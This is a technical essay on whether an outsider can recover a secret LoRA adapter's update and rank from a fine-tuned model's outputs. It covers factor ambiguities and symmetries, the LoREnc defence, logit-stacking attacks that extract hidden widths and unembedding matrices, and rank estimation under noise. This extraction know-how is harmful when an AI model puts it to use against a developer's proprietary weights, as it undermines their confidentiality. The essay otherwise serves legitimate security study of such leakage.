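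Nearly equal singular values also make the singular vectors sensitive to small estimation errors. The matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1.001]] has singular vectors along the two axes, but an estimate with an error of just 0.001 in both off-diagonal entries has singular vectors rotated by about 32 degrees. Comparing the products ΔW, rather than the individual vectors, is therefore a safer way to judge whether two updates match.

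Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025), in *PHLoRA*, turn the standard form back into factors by splitting each singular value evenly:

B = UΣ^½ and A = Σ^½Vᵀ

Here U and V contain the singular vectors and Σ the singular values. Vasani and colleagues apply this decomposition to the difference between two sets of weights they already have. An outsider who recovered ΔW could produce a working adapter file the same way, but its factors would almost certainly differ from those the developer trained.

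Comparing raw factors can be misleading. Han and colleagues trained models to predict the attributes of an adapter's training images from its weights. On adapters trained on photographs of faces, their method, which uses the standard form, had a macro-F1 (an accuracy score averaged over attributes) of 50.4 per cent. A simple network that read the raw factors scored 7.7. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the ambiguity may not explain the whole gap. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduced GL-net, a network designed to give the same answer for every equivalent pair of factors. GL-net scored 48.6 on the faces, but only 1.2 on adapters trained on emotional text, where the simple network scored 2.9.

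### LoREnc hides the factors but not their product

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses the freedom in the factors as part of a defence for models that run on customers' devices. It removes the strongest singular components, usually four, from each base matrix and adds them to the adapter. It then decomposes the enlarged adapter, keeps the strongest components as keys in secure hardware, and stores the rest on the device. Finally, it rotates the stored factors with a random orthogonal matrix.

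Factors that come straight from a singular value decomposition have exactly perpendicular columns in B and rows in A, which trained factors normally don't have. The rotation removes this visible clue but leaves the stored product unchanged, so anyone with the rotated factors can recompute the product's standard form. A second clue remains because splitting the singular values evenly makes BᵀB equal to AAᵀ. Ordinary training would not normally produce this equality, and it survives any rotation. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a detector designed for the purpose might still recognise protected adapters.

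LoREnc relies on missing components and hardware keys for secrecy. It mainly protects the base weights, which are public in the setting considered here. A device with the keys computes W + BA exactly, and Ahn and colleagues found no change in perplexity for GPT-2 or Llama 3. Someone who queries an authorised model therefore sees the same outputs as without the defence, and can learn just as much about ΔW.

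### What the frozen base rules out

Two different updates can also be equivalent, because transformers have symmetries of their own. Many of these change the coordinates of a vector inside the network. If one matrix W₁ produces the vector and another matrix W₂ reads it, replacing them with GW₁ and W₂G⁻¹ changes the vector but not the result. For an outsider who knows nothing about the weights, both versions are equally plausible. When the base is known and frozen, the adapter has to make the entire change. Writing W₁ for the base matrix plus its update, the new update is

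ΔW₁′ = ΔW₁ + (G − I)W₁

so the change must fit within the adapter's rank. A random reordering of the 14,336 neurons in a feed-forward block, for example, would change the matrix that produces them by a matrix of rank 4,096, the maximum possible. A rank-8 adapter can't make that change.

Swapping just two neurons changes each matrix by only rank one. But in a gated block, the developer would have to adapt all three feed-forward matrices, and each adapter would need one spare rank for the swap. The change would also be large. With weights of about 0.02, swapping two unrelated rows of 4,096 entries changes the matrix by a Frobenius norm of about 2.6, so an outsider who considers only small updates can ignore swaps.

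Rotating the residual stream fails for a different reason. It would have to change the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding matrix, and developers usually freeze both. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this symmetry holds strictly only for networks with RMSNorm, whose scaling depends on a vector's length, which rotation doesn't change. A reflection I − 2uuᵀ, where u has length one, also preserves length and changes each matrix that reads or writes the stream by only rank one. It still fails when the embeddings are frozen, because the embeddings of a large vocabulary normally span the whole space, so no reflection leaves them all unchanged.

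Putterman and colleagues likewise observe that adapters generally lack the outer permutation symmetries of ordinary networks. They link this to the success of simple methods for merging fine-tuned models. Models trained from scratch are much harder to merge because of their permutation symmetries.

Outputs can leave a change of coordinates undetermined only if the developer has adapted the matrices on both sides of it. Kim and Kim (2026) explain in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* that when the base is unknown, outputs determine only the combined query-key matrix of each head, after merging any heads that share one. If the developer adapts the query matrix but freezes the key matrix, and the key matrix is known and has full rank, the combined matrix determines the query matrix. When Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value projections of GPT-3, they froze the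 key and output projections, so no such change was possible.

### Query and key changes that cancel

Now let the developer adapt both the query and key matrices of one head, without position encoding. If a token with activation x attends to one with activation y, the score is

(W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀW_QᵀW_K y

Replace W_Q with GW_Q and W_K with G⁻ᵀW_K, where G⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The score doesn't change, because GᵀG⁻ᵀ = I. To keep the changes small in rank, choose G = I + pqᵀ for two vectors p and q with qᵀp ≠ −1. Its inverse transpose is

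G⁻ᵀ = I − qpᵀ/(1 + qᵀp)

so the two matrices change by

p(qᵀW_Q) and −q(pᵀW_K)/(1 + qᵀp)

Each change is a column times a row, so it has rank one. The scores are exactly the same for every x and y.

For a check by hand, take p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1), so that G = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and G⁻ᵀ = [[1, 0], [−1, 1]]. Let the adapted matrices be

W_Q = [[1, 2], [0, 1]] and W_K = [[1, 0], [1, 1]]

The new query and key matrices are [[1, 3], [0, 1]] and [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. The original and new pairs both give W_QᵀW_K = [[1, 0], [3, 1]]. The query matrix has changed by [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and the key matrix by [[0, 0], [−1, 0]]. Both changes have rank one.

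The new updates must also stay within the adapters' rank limits. Adding a column times a row to a rank-8 matrix raises its rank to 9, unless the column already lies in the matrix's column space or the row in its row space. In the small example, suppose the developer's query update is [[0.5, 0], [0, 0]] and the key update is [[0, 0], [0, 0.5]], each with a rank limit of one. The new updates are [[0.5, 1], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [−1, 0.5]], which still have rank one. If the developer's query update had been [[0, 0], [0.5, 0]] instead, the new one would be [[0, 1], [0.5, 0]], which has rank two and exceeds the limit.

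In a single head, an outsider can always arrange for the changes to fit. Write the two updates as B_Q A_Q and B_K A_K, and choose

G = I + B_Q S B_Kᵀ

where S is any 8×8 matrix for which G is invertible. The query factor B_Q stays the same while A_Q becomes A_Q + S B_Kᵀ W_Q, so the query update still has rank at most 8. The key update likewise keeps its factor B_K. S has 64 entries, so with a rank-8 adapter on each matrix, the outputs leave 64 degrees of freedom undetermined, in addition to those lost in the factors. When the head is much narrower than the model, almost every adapter has only these alternatives.

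### Several heads and rotary encoding

Real models have several heads in each layer, and a LoRA adapter normally has one rank limit for the whole query matrix. This removes the freedom for almost every adapter that uses its full rank. G has to act on each head separately, so if p belongs to one head, p is zero on all the others. To have this freedom, an adapter in the running example would need a direction in its column space that is zero on 31 of the 32 heads, and an eight-dimensional space of vectors with 4,096 entries almost never contains one.

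The only other possibility would be to change many heads at once so that the rank still doesn't increase. To rule this out, multiply the new query update by W_Q⁻¹ on the right, which doesn't affect its rank:

ΔW_Q′W_Q⁻¹ = ΔW_Q W_Q⁻¹ + (G − I)

We can divide this matrix into 32×32 blocks, one for each pair of heads. G − I is zero outside the diagonal blocks, so the off-diagonal blocks stay the same. With at least three heads, the unchanged blocks of a typical rank-8 matrix determine the diagonal ones, just as three entries determined the fourth in the 2×2 example. G must therefore be the identity.

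Three heads of width one are enough to test this argument. Let the adapted W_Q be the 3×3 identity, and let every entry of the rank-one update be 0.1. A diagonal G can change only the three diagonal entries of the update. For the result to have rank one, the first diagonal entry times 0.1 must equal 0.1 × 0.1, so that entry must still be 0.1. The same applies to the other two diagonal entries.

A trained adapter could still be an exception, for instance if training concentrated one of its query directions and one of its key directions in the same head.

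Rotary position encoding, which Llama and many other recent models use, restricts G further. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score then has a rotation R between the two matrices:

xᵀW_QᵀR W_K y

The score stays the same at every distance between tokens only if G commutes with R. Tran and colleagues show that G can then only rotate and rescale each pair of entries separately. For a head of width 128, this leaves G with 128 free numbers instead of 16,384.

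G can no longer be I + pqᵀ, because any change to a pair that combines a rotation and a scaling has rank two. In the small example, if two tokens both have the activation (1, 0) and their relative rotation is 90 degrees, the score is −1 with the original matrices but 0 with the new ones. Setting G = 2I instead doubles the queries and halves the keys, so every score stays the same, and the change to each matrix has rank two.

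Tran and colleagues also prove that, for almost all weights, a single attention layer with rotary encoding has only two other kinds of symmetry: reordering its heads and changing the coordinates between a head's value and output matrices. Their theorem assumes that every head has its own keys and values and that the layer can receive any real vectors. As far as they know, nobody has fully described the symmetries that act across the layers of a deep model, so a complete transformer could have others.

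### Value and output, up and down

Rotary encoding doesn't act between the value and output matrices. Within one head, the attention weights combine the vectors W_V y from several tokens, and W_O maps the result to the residual stream. Replacing W_V with GW_V and W_O with W_O G⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. With G = I + pqᵀ, the changes are

p(qᵀW_V) and −(W_O p)qᵀ/(1 + qᵀp)

both of which have rank one. Using the same p and q as before, let W_V = [[1, 2], [0, 1]] and W_O = [[1, 0], [1, 1]]. They become [[1, 3], [0, 1]] and [[1, −1], [1, 0]]. Both pairs have the product W_O W_V = [[1, 2], [1, 3]].

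With a single head, 64 degrees of freedom again remain undetermined, this time through G = I + B_V S A_O, where B_V is the first factor of the value update and A_O is the second factor of the output update. When one rank limit covers several heads, this freedom also disappears for almost every full-rank adapter, because the adapter's column space contains no direction confined to a single head.

A gated feed-forward block computes

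W_D [φ(W_G x) ⊙ (W_U x)]

where W_G is the gate matrix, W_U the up matrix, W_D the down matrix, φ the nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplication entry by entry. Because this multiplication treats each neuron separately, mixing neurons through a general G would change the result. But an outsider can multiply one row of W_U by any nonzero number c and divide the matching column of W_D by c. Each matrix then changes by rank one.

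For example, let one neuron have the up row (0.4, 0.2), the down column (1, 3) and a gate value of 0.5. On x = (1, 1), the up row gives 0.6, the gate reduces this to 0.3, and the neuron adds (0.3, 0.9) to the output. Multiplying the up row by c = 2 and dividing the down column by c changes them to (0.8, 0.4) and (0.5, 1.5), but the neuron still adds (0.3, 0.9).

If an update already has the maximum rank allowed, rescaling a neuron keeps it within that limit only if the neuron's own direction lies in the column space of the up update or its up weights lie in the row space. A typical rank-8 adapter meets neither condition, and rescaling several neurons at once doesn't help.

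### What a spare rank allows

These restrictions disappear if the outsider allows a higher rank than the update has. With one spare rank in each up and down adapter, the outsider can rescale any one of the 14,336 neurons by any nonzero number. This gives 14,336 separate families of updates that fit all the outputs perfectly.

In Llama models, four query heads share each set of keys and values. To keep the outputs identical, any change to a shared key must be matched in all four query heads, and any change to a shared value must be matched in the four corresponding parts of the output matrix. The table lists the smallest such change for each pair of matrices.

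| Adapted matrices | Change that cancels | Rank added to each |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key, separate heads, no rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix in one head | 1 and 1 |
| Query and key in Llama, with rotary encoding | Rotating or rescaling one pair of entries | 8 and 2 |
| Value and output in Llama | Any invertible matrix in one value head | 1 and 4 |
| Up and down in a gated block | Rescaling one neuron | 1 and 1 |

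An adapter that uses its full rank can still come close to these exceptions. Suppose the smallest singular value is very small in both the up and down updates. Dropping the corresponding component from each would barely change most outputs, and a large rescaling of one neuron could take their place. The new weights would be very different from the developer's but give almost the same outputs. Exact equivalence is rare at full rank, but near-equivalence may be much more common, and an outsider with noisy measurements can't distinguish the two.

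### Moving an update to another layer

Updates can also be equivalent when they are in different layers. Consider two layers with no nonlinear function between them, so that the output is W₂W₁x. If the developer adds ΔW to W₁, the output changes by W₂ΔWx. An update to W₂ can produce exactly the same change:

ΔW₂ = W₂ΔW W₁⁻¹

since ΔW₂W₁x = W₂ΔWx. Multiplying by invertible matrices doesn't affect rank, so a rank-8 update to one layer becomes a rank-8 update to the other. Residual connections make no difference, because a layer that adds W₁x to x is still a linear layer with the matrix I + W₁. In a stack of invertible linear layers, an outsider therefore can't tell which layer the developer adapted, however many prompts they send.

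As a check, let ΔW be the usual 2×2 update, with

W₁ = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and W₂ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

The formula gives ΔW₂ = [[0.45, −0.3], [0.3, −0.2]], which has rank one. For x = (1, 2), the update to the first layer gives ΔWx = (0.1, 0.2), which W₂ maps to (0.3, 0.2). If the update is in the second layer instead, W₁x = (2, 2), and ΔW₂ maps this to the same (0.3, 0.2).

When the layers are invertible, an outsider can tell which one was changed only if there is a nonlinear function between them. For example, the network y = b tanh(ax) has an inner weight a and an outer weight b, both equal to 1 in the base model. Raising a to 1.1 gives tanh(1.1x), while raising b to 1.1 gives 1.1 tanh(x). At x = 1 the outputs are 0.800 and 0.838, which are easy to tell apart. At x = 0.1, where tanh is almost linear, both are about 0.1096 and differ by less than 0.0001.

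In a real transformer, no nonlinearity separates a head's value and output matrices, but an update to one generally can't be replaced by an update to the other because the head is narrow. The value matrix of one head reduces 4,096 dimensions to 128, so it has no inverse. An update to the value matrix can make the head's output depend on parts of the activation that the original matrix discards, and no update to the output matrix can recover them. Likewise, an update to the output matrix can write to parts of the residual stream that the original output matrix never reaches, which no change to the value matrix can reproduce.

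### Several adapted layers

When the developer adapts several layers, the first-order effects of the updates add up:

Δz ≈ Σ_ℓ Σ_t J_ℓ,t(x) ΔW_ℓ h_ℓ,t(x)

where ℓ runs over the adapted matrices and t over the token positions. An outsider sees only the total. Two sets of updates are indistinguishable to first order if their differences in the separate layers add up to zero on every prompt. In the linear stack above, this is always possible, because the equations for one layer are the equations for the other in different coordinates.

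In a nonlinear network, the activations h and Jacobians J vary with the prompt, and they vary differently in different layers. This is enough to separate the updates even in the first-order approximation, which is linear in the weight changes but not in the input. For the small tanh network, changing the inner weight by δa and the outer weight by δb changes the output by about

δa · x(1 − tanh²x) + δb · tanh x

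The two coefficients depend on x in different ways, so outputs at two different positive inputs determine both changes. The effect of an output error on the estimates depends heavily on which inputs the outsider uses. With x = 1 and x = 2, an error of 0.001 in the first output shifts the estimate of δa by about 0.003. With x = 0.1 and x = 0.2, the same error shifts it by about 0.5. Most of a real change to the inner weight could appear as a change to the outer one with these smaller inputs.

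The local identifiability test extends directly to several adapted matrices. The outsider computes one set of coefficients for each matrix, places the sets side by side, and calculates the rank of the combined table. For rank-8 adapters on all seven matrices in all 32 layers, the rank can be at most 20,957,184, the total number of degrees of freedom. For almost every adapter that uses its full rank, the cancelling changes derived here wouldn't reduce that total. The rank could still be lower if the prompts don't reveal enough or if the layers have a symmetry that nobody has described.

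## Whether output differences reveal the adapter's rank

Every count of unknowns so far has assumed that the outsider knows the adapter's rank, but a developer who keeps the adapter secret will probably keep its rank secret too. If the outsider guesses too low, no update of that rank fits the outputs. Guessing too high means the outsider needs more data, and when the developer has adapted several matrices, one extra rank in each can allow thousands of families of updates with identical outputs.

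A short calculation on a transformer's outputs directly gives a rank for its last matrix, but it fails for an adapter deeper in the network.

### Reading the width from stacked logits

In early 2024, Carlini and colleagues used this calculation to find the widths of commercial models whose owners had never published them. They sent n random prompts, with n larger than the width d, and placed the resulting logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Each logit vector is the unembedding matrix W times a final activation, so

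Q = WH

where the columns of H are the final activations. Because W has only d columns, the rank of Q can't exceed d, even though each logit vector may have 100,000 entries. Once the outsider has d independent logit vectors, every further one is a combination of those.

In exact arithmetic, Q would have d nonzero singular values and the rest would be zero. Rounding makes the rest very small instead, so Carlini and colleagues sorted the values and looked for the largest ratio between neighbours. On five of six open models, this largest drop came within one place of the true width d. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method missed 11 dimensions, which appeared in 64-bit arithmetic with singular values far below the others. OpenAI confirmed the widths the team found for five of its models, including 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage.

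The same decomposition recovers W up to a linear transformation. Writing Q = UΣVᵀ and multiplying by V on the right gives

UΣ = WHV = WG

where G = HV is an unknown d×d matrix. The final normalisation step narrows this down. It places every final activation on a sphere, which W maps to an ellipsoid, and fitting that ellipsoid leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the refinement only on a 14-million-parameter model, because the computing time can grow with the sixth power of d.

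Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same method independently. Among nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo, they saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the apparent width. About 500 corrupted outputs would explain the excess. A provider can also raise the apparent width on purpose. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide by adding small random components to its logits.

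### An adapter on the unembedding matrix

Now suppose the secret update is on W itself and nothing else has changed. Each output difference is ΔW times an activation that the outsider can compute, so the stacked differences are

D = ΔWH = B(AH)

and D has rank r as soon as the prompts excite all r directions that A reads. With a rank-8 adapter, 20 varied prompts would give eight nonzero singular values and twelve zeros. In the usual 2×2 example, the activations (1, 2) and (1, 0) give the differences (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.6). Both are multiples of (1, 2), so the rank is one.

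With log-probabilities, the constant shared by all tokens on a prompt can raise the rank of D by one. Subtracting each column's average over the vocabulary removes this constant.

This works even if the developer has also adapted inner layers, so that the outsider no longer knows the final activation x. The adapted logits are Wx + ΔWx. The outsider knows W, so they can remove the part of each logit vector that lies in W's column space. The remainder comes only from ΔWx, and the matrix formed by stacking these remainders still has rank r for almost every update. Finlayson and colleagues considered the harder case where W is also unknown, and left open how to find the low-rank change efficiently.

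Counting dimensions also tolerates noise well. Khilar added random noise to the logits of a toy model with 64 dimensions and typical logits of about 1. With noise of 0.0001, the 64th singular value was 24,800 times the 65th. With noise of 1, the ratio fell to 2.56, but the method still gave the correct width. Over the same range, the error in the recovered matrix grew from 0.000003 to 0.036. Noise would make an adapter's rank harder to count than the model's width, because output differences are usually much smaller than the logits and the same noise could hide them.

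If only inner weights have changed, the adapted logits stay in the column space of the unembedding matrix W. When the logits change but their subspace does not, Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as a sign of partial fine-tuning or a change to a hidden prompt. The outsider can conclude that W is probably untouched, but cannot infer the rank of an inner adapter from the unchanged subspace.

### Why the calculation fails for an inner layer

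For an adapter in a middle layer, and looking at one token position only, the output difference on prompt i is approximately

Δzᵢ ≈ JᵢB(Ahᵢ)

The output difference for prompt i lies in the column space of JᵢB, which has at most r dimensions. But the Jacobian Jᵢ depends on the prompt, so each difference lies in a different small subspace, and together these subspaces can span a much larger one.

Two prompts are enough to show this. Let both give the activation h = (1, 2), so that the usual rank-one update produces ΔWh = (0.1, 0.2) each time. Suppose the later layers pass this vector on unchanged for one prompt and rotate it by 90 degrees for the other:

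J₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and J₂ = [[0, −1], [1, 0]]

The output differences are (0.1, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.1). Placed side by side, they form a matrix of rank two whose singular values are both 0.224. There is no sign in these values that the update has rank one.

If the Jacobians differed by a rotation of only 10 degrees, the smaller singular value would be about 9 per cent of the larger. The singular values of a stack of output differences can therefore drop at position r when the Jacobian hardly varies between prompts, but the drop fades as the Jacobian varies more.

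The only firm limit on the rank of the stacked matrix is the model's width, which is 4,096 in the running example. With enough varied prompts, the matrix's rank may approach this limit whether the adapter has rank 1 or rank 64. It would then reflect the base model's width, which the outsider already knows, and would not reveal the adapter's rank.

Undoing each Jacobian's effect on its output difference before stacking the differences would restore the low rank. The outsider can do this for some adapters in the final block. In earlier layers, each output difference combines effects from many token positions, each with its own Jacobian, and no single inverse separates them.

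### Fitting one rank after another

The outsider can look for low rank in the update instead of in the outputs. They fit the best update of rank 1, then rank 2, and so on, until the remaining error is no larger than the measurement noise. Each fit uses the known Jacobians in its equations. The variation in these Jacobians, which keeps the stacked matrix from revealing the adapter's rank, supplies new equations for the fit.

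A good fit is weak evidence of the adapter's rank unless there are many more equations than degrees of freedom. In the 2×2 example, a rank-one matrix can match almost any three entries, so only the fourth can reveal that the true rank is two. The 16 full-logit queries required by the earlier count give at most 65,536 equations, only 64 more than the 65,472 degrees of freedom of a rank-8 update. A rank-9 update has 73,647 degrees of freedom, so it could usually match all the equations even if the true rank were 80. With 32 queries, a successful rank-8 fit would have to satisfy about 65,600 more equations than it has degrees of freedom, which would be strong evidence.

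Noise can make the fit continue too long. Suppose the outsider has somehow measured every entry of ΔW with an independent error of standard deviation s. According to Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters*, the largest singular value of the noise alone is about

s(√m + √n)

which is 128s for a 4096×4096 matrix. Adding a ninth component to a rank-8 fit therefore reduces the squared error by about 128²s² = 16,384s², even though the component is pure noise. The increase of 8,175 in the degrees of freedom would suggest a reduction only half as large. An outsider who relied on that count would accept the false component.

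Testing each fit on new prompts avoids this mistake, because a component fitted to noise makes predictions worse. But it doesn't fully deal with the second-order terms that the linear approximation omits, which are part of the adapter's effect and so also appear on new prompts. With enough data, the fit may add false components to account for them. The outsider could instead train adapters of rank 1, 2, 4 and 8 through the full network and compare their predictions. This removes the approximation, but training might not find the best adapter of a given rank.

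The smallest rank that fits the output differences is a lower limit on the adapter's true rank. With exact data, the true update always fits, so the smallest rank can't exceed the true one. It can be lower if the activations from the prompts don't cover every input direction that affects the adapter's output. For example, if every activation lies in a five-dimensional subspace, some update of rank 5 or less will match a rank-8 adapter on every prompt.

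The outsider can also estimate ΔW without choosing a rank in advance, then inspect its singular values. This requires solving for all 16,777,216 entries, which takes at least 4,096 full-logit queries instead of 16.

### The nominal rank and the detectable rank

Suppose the true update ΔW has singular values of 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.05, and noise alone would produce singular values of up to 0.1. The developer set the rank to four, but an outsider who counts only the values above the noise finds three. The fourth component accounts for less than 0.01 per cent of the sum of the squared singular values, so dropping it barely changes the estimate of ΔW.

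If the update is a 4096×4096 matrix, a noise level of 0.1 corresponds to an error of about 0.0008 in each entry. A weak component doesn't simply add its own value to the list. Ahnouch and Elaachak give the standard result that a component below

s(mn)^¼

has no visible effect on the largest singular value of a large noisy matrix. Here that limit is 64s, or 0.05, so the fourth component is exactly at the limit. A component of 0.1 would show up as a singular value of about 0.125, because noise inflates the values it doesn't hide.

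In a simulation, Ahnouch and Elaachak added a rank-4 signal with singular values of 30, 18, 12 and 8.5 to a 128×128 matrix of noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their test kept the two strongest components every time, the third in 35 per cent of runs and the fourth in 2 per cent. Its average rank estimate was 2.3, below the true rank of 4.

An outsider's errors would also be larger in some directions than in others, because prompts excite some directions only weakly. This unevenness can create false components as well as hide real ones. Ahnouch and Elaachak applied a test designed for uniform noise to matrices that contained no signal. It falsely detected at least one component in 98 per cent of the matrices whose rows had unequal noise, compared with 9 per cent of those with uniform noise.

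*How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) accounts for uneven inputs by weighting the update before taking its singular values. For an adapter on the query matrix, it multiplies the update on the right by Σ^½, where Σ = E[hhᵀ] describes how strongly the data excite each input direction, and on the left by a similar matrix for the output side. An update with two singular values of 1 would normally count as rank two. If the data excite one of its input directions 100 times more weakly than the other, and the output side treats both alike, the weighted singular values are 1 and 0.01. At a noise level of 0.1, the update then appears to have rank one, though different prompts could make it appear to have rank two.

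Much of the nominal rank of published adapters may be hard to detect. Ahnouch and Elaachak used the weights of 26 public adapters to examine 684 adapted matrices. The median matrix needed only three components to reach 95 per cent of the sum of squared singular values, and their statistical test kept a median of one component. For four adapters trained for the same task with ranks of 1, 8, 16 and 64, the test kept medians of 0, 1, 1 and 2.5.

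The zero for the rank-one adapter shows that these numbers are not the ranks an outsider would measure, since precise enough measurements would find its one component. The test compares each component with those in shuffled versions of the same factors, not with the noise in a set of queries. The 95 per cent figure is more relevant here, because if most of an update is in three components, the outsider needs much more accurate data to find the rest.

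*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* also found that outputs changed little with the nominal rank. It trained adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 on five datasets, then used classifiers trained on rank-16 adapters to predict the new adapters' subject areas. For each dataset, the output-based classifier gave the same answer at all three ranks. The weight-based classifier labelled all five rank-64 adapters as medical, because the sizes and singular values of the updates shift with rank. Five datasets are very few, and the classifiers predicted subject area, so a method designed to detect rank might still find a difference in the outputs.

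### Intrinsic dimension

A curved set of outputs can span many dimensions even if its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways it can vary, is small. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, since one angle specifies each point, but its linear span has two dimensions. Singular values measure only the linear span.

Khilar used this difference to look beneath the last layer. In the toy model described earlier, the feed-forward block bends the 8-dimensional set of inputs. The final activations spanned 40 dimensions, matching the 8 input dimensions plus one for each of the 32 neurons. To estimate the intrinsic dimension, Khilar applied principal component analysis to small neighbourhoods, where a curved set is nearly flat, and counted the directions in which the points spread out. The estimate was 7 to 8, close to the true value of 8. In a control model with no block beneath the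 last layer, the intrinsic dimension was 62 and the span 64, so the large gap came from the nonlinear block.

The intrinsic dimension of the output differences depends on how many properties of the prompt affect them, so applying the same method to these differences can overestimate or underestimate the adapter's rank r. Suppose a rank-one adapter always writes the same vector, and the Jacobian rotates it by an angle that depends on the prompt. The output differences then form a circle, which has an intrinsic dimension of one. If the Jacobian could turn the vector towards any direction in three-dimensional space, the differences would form a sphere, which has an intrinsic dimension of two, although the update still has rank one. The method can also underestimate the rank. If the prompts vary in only one way, the output differences of a rank-8 adapter form a curve, which has an intrinsic dimension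 of one.

Local estimates are also harder to make with real prompts. Khilar could generate as many nearby inputs as needed by slightly changing the 8 underlying numbers. An outsider can only replace tokens, and replacing even one may move the output too far for the set to look flat.

### Low logit rank concerns a different matrix

Language models also have a kind of low rank that is not directly related to adapters. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, build a matrix with a row for each history (the start of a text) and a column for each pair of a continuation and a candidate next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the history and continuation, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. If the only continuation is the empty one, the result is the matrix of stacked logits that Carlini and colleagues used,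 transposed and centred. With many continuations, the model's width no longer limits the rank.

Golowich and colleagues found that a matrix of much lower rank can approximate this one. For the open model OLMo-7b, the singular values fell roughly as a power law, the i-th value being proportional to i^(−0.536). If the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed rank achieves a given relative error however large the matrix becomes, whereas below 0.5 the rank needed for a small error grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. An untrained 1-billion-parameter version had an exponent of about 0.374, so the low-rank structure comes from training.

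Singular values that follow a power law have no sudden drop to indicate the rank. With an exponent this close to 0.5, even the approximate rank can be large. An infinitely large matrix that followed the law exactly would need about 8,600 components to account for half the sum of its squared singular values.

Subtracting the base model's matrix from the adapted model's matrix would not reveal r either. Suppose the base model has a neuron that is active only when the continuation repeats the history, and whose output weights are zero. A rank-one adapter could change those weights so that the neuron raises one token's logit. If the outsider uses the same 1,000 texts as histories and continuations, that token's part of the difference matrix is a multiple of the 1000×1000 identity, which has rank 1,000. The difference matrix can also have a lower rank than the adapter. If a rank-8 adapter responds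 only to the last token of the continuation, the history has no effect on the change, so all the rows of the difference matrix are identical and its rank is one.

Low logit rank is more useful for copying a model's behaviour than for finding an adapter's rank. Golowich and colleagues produced readable continuations of a text by combining the model's logits on unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. In a later paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), they prove that an efficient algorithm can use logit queries to learn a close approximation to any model whose logit rank is low enough. The theorem requires the approximation error to fall in proportion to 1/d^C as the rank d grows, for some sufficiently large C. In OLMo2-1b, they measured a fall of about 1/d^0.1, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. Even for a model that met the condition,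 the algorithm would learn a distribution over text, not the weights or the rank of any adapter.

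## Where the linear approximation fails

Most of the calculations so far have treated the output difference as a linear function of the update. This can fail in two ways. The linear equations may have a single solution that isn't the developer's update, because they leave out the network's curvature. Or the outputs may not determine the update, in which case more accurate equations wouldn't help.

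A network with one weight shows how the linear estimate can worsen as the update grows. Let its output be tanh(1 + δ), where 1 is the base value and δ is the secret update. The slope of tanh at 1 is 1 − tanh²(1) = 0.420, so the linear estimate of δ is the output difference divided by 0.420. If δ = 0.1, the output rises from 0.7616 to 0.8005 and the estimate is 0.093. If δ = 1, the output is 0.9640 and the estimate is 0.48, less than half the true value.

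The error is pure bias, so it stays the same however many times the query is repeated. But tanh is one-to-one, so an outsider can recover both values of δ exactly by calculating artanh(output) − 1.

At a base value of 5, tanh is nearly flat, with a slope of only 0.00018. For δ = 0.1 the linear estimate is 0.091, a bias only slightly larger than before. But going from outputs back to weights now multiplies any measurement error by about 5,500, so an error of 0.0001 in the output moves the estimate by 0.55, more than five times δ. The exact inverse is no better, because adding 0.0001 to the true output gives a number above 1, where artanh is undefined.

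### What controls the size of the error

Suppose the developer has adapted a single matrix. Let the update grow gradually from zero to its full size, as τΔW with τ running from 0 to 1, and let z(τ) be one logit along the way. For a smooth network, Taylor's theorem gives the exact output difference:

z(1) − z(0) = z′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − τ) z″(τ) dτ

The term z′(0) is the first-order formula, and the integral is everything it omits. Differentiating twice gives

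z″(τ) = Σ_t Σ_t′ (ΔWh_t)ᵀ H_tt′(τ) (ΔWh_t′)

where H_tt′ holds the second derivatives of the logit with respect to the matrix's outputs at positions t and t′. Put all these blocks into one large matrix, and let K be the largest norm it reaches as τ goes from 0 to 1. The omitted part is then at most

½ K Σ_t |ΔWh_t|²

The error therefore depends on how sharply the later layers curve and how strongly the adapter acts on the prompt's activations. In the tanh example, the second derivative at 1 is −0.64. For δ = 0.1, the second-order term is −0.0032, and the full omitted part is −0.0031.

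How much this error affects recovery depends on its size relative to the linear term, Σ_t g_tᵀΔWh_t. If the adapter's output ΔWh_t is almost perpendicular to g_t, the linear term nearly vanishes and the omitted terms can make up most of the output difference. The same adapter can therefore appear to have a linear effect on one token's logit but a strongly nonlinear effect on another's.

The outsider can't shrink the secret update. They can only look for prompts on which its effect is small, and this weakens the signal too. Suppose that a prompt scales the adapter's contribution by ε, so that the linear signal is gε, the omitted part is ½Kε² and the noise is s. The relative error is

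(½Kε² + s) / (gε)

which is smallest at ε = √(2s/K), where it equals √(2sK)/g. A larger ε increases the bias and a smaller one lets noise dominate. Averaging N repetitions divides s by √N, but the best achievable error only falls by the fourth root of N. Halving it takes 16 times as many queries, instead of the usual four.

Even this assumes that the outsider can choose ε. For most matrices, normalisation roughly fixes the size of the activations, so the outsider can only turn them towards directions that the adapter ignores. A rank-8 update sends 4,088 of 4,096 input dimensions to zero, but the outsider doesn't know these directions in advance.

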